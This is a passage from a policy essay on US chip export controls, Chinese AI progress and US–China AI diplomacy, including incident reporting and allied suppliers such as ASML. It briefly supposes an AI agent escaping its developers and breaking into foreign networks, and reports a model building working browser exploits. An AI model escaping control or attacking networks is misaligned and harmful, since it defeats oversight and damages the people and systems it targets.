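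China's position is much less desperate than Japan's was. It can make some AI chips itself, and its armed forces can still operate without American ones. The defenders are probably right that some denial helps deterrence, especially where a chip or machine has a clear military use. Their argument for a broad and permanent lead is weaker, because the benefit to deterrence becomes less certain while the harm to a peaceful China keeps growing.

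### What the controls have achieved

By early December 2026, the best Chinese AI models were a few months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a broad index of AI ability. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level the American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found that the best open models had been about four months behind, on average, since January 2026.

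The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Another Epoch AI study, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), rated GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, earlier that year. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

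A six-month lag may not matter much for some military uses. GLM-5.3 trails the best American model, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It studied published security fixes and attacked the flaws before the fixes had reached users.

These figures do not measure how much the controls have slowed China. They compare open models with closed ones, and American open models are further behind than Chinese ones. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the leading closed models by 177 days, although the US government did not restrict Amazon's access to chips. Something other than chip controls must explain Amazon's gap, and it may explain part of Moonshot's. Laboratories in both countries may also have stronger unreleased models.

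Measuring the controls' effect requires knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them. The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models in cybersecurity could mean that the controls are failing, or that the gap would have narrowed faster without them. Chinese laboratories can also catch up by learning from published American research and by training on American models' answers.

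The controls were also never complete, because Chinese companies could buy slightly weaker chips and rent restricted ones abroad. Galeev and Sastry note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips that ended up with Huawei. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, two weeks before the rule on rented computing took effect, so its score is not evidence of that rule's effect.

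The supply of computing power better indicates how the controls might matter. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But the rest of the world received only about 18 per cent, even though most of it faced much lighter controls than China did. American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres and would probably have had the largest share even without the controls.

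Moonshot has been short of computing power. It stopped taking new subscribers in July, three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because it could not meet demand, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). A company can build an excellent model and still lack the computing power to run enough copies of it. For an army that wants to use thousands of AI agents at once, the number of copies could matter more than a small difference in quality.

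Moonshot also depends on chips in other countries. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the company expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to those chips completely. This is the most direct evidence that the controls can slow AI development, but it is a forecast about one company, and Moonshot may find other chips.

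Weak Chinese demand for the H200 does not show that China has enough chips of its own. Companies may have disliked the conditions attached to the sales, or the Chinese government may have discouraged them from buying. Some companies could also rent better chips abroad until the November rule.

Export controls are unlikely to work as well against China as CoCom's did against the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry think CoCom broadly worked, despite a great deal of smuggling. Soviet agencies bid against one another for the same computers and wasted some of what they obtained as a result. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* adds that the Soviet bloc traded little with the West, which made the rules easier to enforce. China trades with almost everyone, recruits engineers from leading foreign companies and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals.

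### Whether the hedge has time to work

Governments dealing with AI may have much less time than NATO, which had twenty years between the Harmel Report and the INF Treaty to learn what Soviet leaders wanted and adjust its policy.

The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Its members put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

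These forecasters draw on much of the same evidence, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. But diplomacy would look slow even if their forecasts were several years too early. The American and Chinese governments held their second formal talks on AI 28 months after their first.

A short lead could also become more important once AI speeds up AI research. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year and China is three months behind, the United States is about 19 per cent ahead. If AI made research ten times faster, ability would double every 1.2 months, and the same three-month delay would leave the United States with more than five times China's ability. With a six-month delay, it would have 32 times China's ability.

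This arithmetic helps explain why some Americans want even a small extension of the lead and why a security-seeking China might fear one. If Chinese leaders expected research to speed up in this way, they could not dismiss a delay of a few months as a commercial nuisance.

There are good reasons to doubt that the lead would be decisive. Research may not speed up nearly that much, because scientists still have to run experiments and companies have to build data centres. Even a large advantage in software takes time to become an advantage in weapons. China would reach the same level a few months later, so the United States would have to do something irreversible in the meantime, and it is not obvious what.

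James Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. China, for example, could protect its nuclear forces with decoys, random movements and computers kept off any network. American planners could never fully test a plan to destroy all of those forces at once, and if the plan only partly succeeded, China could still destroy several American cities.

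The American nuclear monopoly is also a discouraging example. It lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and it did not give the United States control over Soviet behaviour, since Soviet leaders still blockaded West Berlin.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether more time would help. Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which governments are guessing about each other. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but neither government seems eager to reveal its best work.

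Chip controls may give the United States what Jervis called a margin of time and error by keeping it safely ahead of China, although they do not slow American laboratories and so do not postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. American companies could use that margin to test a model for an extra month or two without China overtaking them. But Trump has cited the American lead as a reason to avoid new guardrails. If the United States uses its whole lead to go faster, the controls will give it no extra time to find out whether it has misjudged China.

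## Do the controls and the talks help or hinder each other?

Chip controls have so far done less damage to the AI talks than their critics feared. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule on rented computing took effect, and neither called off the AI dialogue. NATO's ministers thought in 1967 that military strength would make talks more productive, but there is little sign that the chip controls have done so. The controls and the talks have mostly continued in parallel because both governments have tried to keep them separate.

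### Complaints from Beijing

Chinese leaders have objected to the controls even while reaching agreements with the United States. In Lima in November 2024, Xi accepted the sentence on nuclear decisions but told Biden that "small yard, high fence", his officials' phrase for strict controls on a short list of technologies, was not a policy for a major country. Three months later in Paris, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who had taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, said that worsening U.S.–China relations were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks.

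Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, urged the United States in September 2026 not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). In the same interview, he cited the incident channel as proof that the two countries could cooperate on AI.

A government that wanted the controls lifted would say they harmed cooperation whether or not they did, so its conduct is better evidence than its statements. Xinhua reported that after BIS issued the rule on rented computing, China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. American officials could reply that they had broken no promise about chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had excluded chip controls from the September talks.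 Both governments could feel cheated if they remember the negotiations differently.

Yet the Chinese ministries threatened countermeasures without threatening the AI dialogue. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi was still promoting cooperation on AI two days after BIS issued the rule. In *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026), Zhao Minghao, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American restriction went further.

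The controls could also discourage full reporting through the incident channel. If a Chinese company had trained an escaped AI agent on smuggled Nvidia chips, a full warning to the United States might reveal the chips. The company would have an extra reason to hide the incident from its government, and the government would have a reason to leave details out of the warning. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggling would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third.

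The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export rules. American aviation regulators similarly waive penalties for pilots who promptly report certain unintentional mistakes. Neither government is known to have proposed such an agreement for AI.

### The talks China suspended in 2024

On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation because of continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had held only one round, in November 2023. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States.

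Four months later, Xi agreed to the sentence on nuclear decisions. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so negotiations had begun before the suspension and continued through it. Sullivan also visited Beijing that August and met Xi. The suspension had closed one channel between officials, but the channel between the leaders stayed open.

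China had reacted similarly in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled several military dialogues and suspended talks on climate change. But it has usually answered chip controls with economic measures. The day after BIS tightened its rules in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment.

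This pattern is mildly reassuring for AI diplomacy, though it rests on a handful of cases. China may see chips as an economic dispute and Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty. It may also prefer to cancel talks it values little, and it had little interest in negotiating limits on its nuclear arsenal. If so, China might cancel the AI dialogue during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two governments would most need to explain what their military systems were doing.

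Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983 to protest against the same missiles they were discussing. American officials have made a similar walkout less likely by keeping chips off the agenda, but they have also left China's main complaint about American AI policy to other negotiators.

The leaders' channel relies on a personal friendship and may not outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Officials who already know one another could keep talking even if a new president has no such friendship with China's leader.

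### Chips for magnets

The two governments have sometimes bargained directly over chip controls. On 4 April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and magnets containing them. Car factories in several countries ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

Later that April, the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* explains that supporters of the ban saw the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint, because Chinese companies needed it to run trained models. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell.

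In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the concession was part of the trade deal over magnets, and Bessent described the ban as a negotiating chip. China gained less than it might have from the reversal, because its regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

A larger exchange followed that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October China sharply widened its rare earth controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government agreed to suspend its new rule for a year.

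NATO's 1979 missile decision showed that a government can offer to trade away a source of strength without making it less valuable. But the allies wanted the Soviet Union to give up missiles in return. In the H20 deal, the United States mostly recovered minerals that China had cut off a few months earlier. It obtained no known limit on Chinese military AI and no promise about safety. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that cutting off minerals was a good way to loosen chip controls, a lesson that a government would especially want to avoid teaching an expansionist rival.

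The deal can be fairly defended because the H20 was well below Nvidia's best chips, and the United States kept its restrictions on more powerful ones. Refusing to bargain might also have closed more American factories and left China with less reason to behave better.

The lesson may be to trade marginal controls for concessions more closely related to them. For example, the United States could license some medical computing in return for inspections of how the buyer used it. Unlike a sale of chips for magnets, that would give a peaceful China a way to obtain chips and give American officials information they do not have now.

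China's minerals also act as a deterrent, because American officials must consider the possible consequences of a new restriction. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. But this deterrent did not stop the rule on rented computing, and on 24 November 2026 China extended the pause in its gallium, germanium and antimony ban despite the rule. The Straits Times quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, as saying that China was "having some patience" but still had many options.

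China's patience may be temporary. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before the deadline for data centres to obtain licences. China could therefore wait to see whether American officials enforce the rule before deciding how to respond.

### Support at home

In 1971 the prospect of troop talks helped Nixon defeat Mansfield's proposal to withdraw American soldiers from Europe. The politics of AI in Washington are mostly the reverse. Chip controls have support in both parties and do not need talks to survive, while a president who talks to China about AI has to show that he is not being soft.

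Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials thought the United States could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from discussions of AI safety. This defence of the talks appeals to suspicious Americans and might persuade Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a strong reason to say as little as possible.

Talks can also threaten the controls, though the danger has come mainly from trade negotiations. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the administration had held back some new export controls to avoid upsetting its trade talks with China. There is no comparable evidence that officials relaxed a control to help the AI dialogue.

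Trump's personal sympathies also matter. After Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026, Trump lobbied the company to bring him back, and it did. Huang is one of the best-known American supporters of selling advanced chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Trump's support for Huang was very reassuring to the Chinese. Trump's views on trade are probably a better guide to whether the controls will last than the AI talks are.

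### The argument over combining them

Some American critics would drop the talks and strengthen the controls. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an AI agreement would bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from a general slowdown because it is behind, and that inspectors could not catch it cheating because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign.

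Sean Durns adds in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* that elected leaders who sign an agreement are often reluctant to admit it has failed.

These critics have a strong example in the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. An unverified cap on AI capabilities could fail in the same way. The INF Treaty worked much better for years, but inspectors could watch the missiles being destroyed.

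The argument is much weaker against what the two governments have actually agreed to. Neither the Lima statement nor the incident channel limits what an American laboratory may build. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would be no worse informed than it would be without a channel, as long as it had not assumed from China's silence that nothing had gone wrong.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative may also work only for a limited time. They cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good enforcement could make it ten. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, drafted most of the section containing these estimates. Once the chokepoints weakened, the United States would face a more capable China and have few established ways to talk to it.

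Other critics would keep the talks and drop most of the controls. The Cairo Review essay puts the cost to companies such as Nvidia and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, at hundreds of billions of dollars. It argues that the controls have blocked an international safety regime, because no rules for AI can work worldwide without China. It also warns that China might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to building AGI with chips made there.

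"Blocked" now looks too strong. Since the essay appeared in 2025, the two governments have agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel, even as the United States has tightened some of its controls. But both agreements have little substance, and China may still refuse to accept serious safety rules from a country that is trying to hold back China's AI industry, as the essay argues.

The claim that controls defeat themselves by making China build its own chips is also hard to test, because China set out to rely less on foreign chips years before 2022. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told an interviewer China was probably still many years behind, though an official defending the controls would be expected to think so. Controls could speed up China's efforts and still leave it worse off for a decade.

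Supporters of managed competition would keep both the controls and the talks. Sullivan argues that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. He also partly answers those who think China gave up nothing by agreeing to the Lima statement. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to depart from Russia's position to agree. That was a small concession, but a government that was only pretending to care might not have made it.

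Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, wants the United States to compete for specific interests such as security and prosperity. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he calls it infeasible and probably reckless to expect competition to make the Chinese state collapse. He wants the United States to compete to build and use better AI but avoid a "race to the bottom".

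A Chinese official might struggle to tell this policy from an attempt to keep China down, especially since Kahl concedes that Americans do not agree on where the competition should end.

Managed competition still fits the record better than either alternative. The controls have not ended the talks, and the AI talks have not weakened the controls. The worked example's *k*, the damage that strength does to talks, therefore appears fairly low. But nobody knows what China would have agreed to without the controls, so the real damage could be larger than the cancelled meetings suggest.

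### Fifteen governments and one

The Harmel Report committed fifteen governments to one policy. Each had a chance to change the text, and France did so repeatedly. The United States writes most chip policy in Washington but needs foreign companies to make it work. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment.

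Dutch and Japanese officials had some say in their countries' export controls. The Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 both countries introduced their own licensing rules for other equipment. But The Cairo Review essay says the American controls of 2022 had drawn them in against their will.

A bill in Congress would leave allies less choice. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would cover both ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips, and support for machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. If they refused, the Commerce Department would impose restrictions itself.

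The bill's supporters make the serious argument that an American ban achieves little if a Chinese factory can buy a similar machine from an ally. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China probably could not make its own chips for years without the equipment the bill covers, as quoted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

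The Dutch government has objected loudly, with trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma saying that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament told Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

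The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Chinese state media readily publicize such quarrels, but the one People's Daily Online reported here is real. France made much the same demand in 1967, and the other allies accepted it in the Harmel Report.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the MATCH Act. The table shows what the main suppliers gain and lose from American chip policy as it stood then.

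| Supplier | Part in the chip industry | Main gain | Main loss or risk | Seat in the US–China AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's chipmaking machines | Slower growth of Chinese military technology; access to American parts | Chinese sales and Chinese retaliation | None |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | A slower military rival nearby | Chinese customers and mineral supplies | None |
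| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Large orders from American chip designers | Uncertainty over its companies' factories in China | None |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips | Large orders and a stronger American interest in its defence | Chinese customers; danger of becoming a target | None |

Japan could lose a lot, because Tokyo Electron, its leading maker of chip equipment, earned more than 40 per cent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix lost their open-ended permission to send American equipment to their Chinese factories at the end of 2025 and had to seek annual approval instead. Both countries share the security benefits with the United States, but they bear economic losses that American officials may not weigh heavily.

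A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows how an ally can depend on talks it does not attend. Nexperia was covered by the BIS rule of September 2025 on companies half owned by listed firms. A day later the Dutch government gave itself powers over the company's decisions, citing concerns about its management. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of simple but necessary chips. The shipments resumed after Trump and Xi reached their truce in South Korea, in talks that did not include the Dutch.

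The AI dialogue has the same structure. Only the two governments can use the incident channel, and they have published no arrangement for passing warnings to other countries. If a Chinese AI agent broke into Dutch and American networks, the Netherlands might have to rely on American officials to find out what China knew. The third country involved in Shenzhen was Russia, which joined the declaration on nuclear war.

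American and Soviet negotiators also held many of their Cold War talks without allies present. But during the missile negotiations of the 1980s, American officials regularly briefed and consulted European governments through a special NATO group. Those governments could then tell their voters the terms the United States was offering for not deploying the missiles. No similar group is publicly known for the AI talks.

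Britain has less control over chip supplies but might have more to offer in diplomacy. It brought China and the United States together at an AI safety summit in 2023. At 2024 meetings described in Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on A.I. Competition with China*, some British participants wanted to seek a "common cause" with China on AI safety. The American side of the project warned that the United States was losing important allies through aggressive trade enforcement.

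Consultation could help the controls as well as the talks. In 1967 several governments needed the promise of détente to justify military spending to their voters. A Dutch minister who knew what China could do to get a restriction lifted would likewise find it easier to defend ASML's lost sales in parliament. American officials have not given the Dutch that argument, and the MATCH Act would set them a deadline instead.
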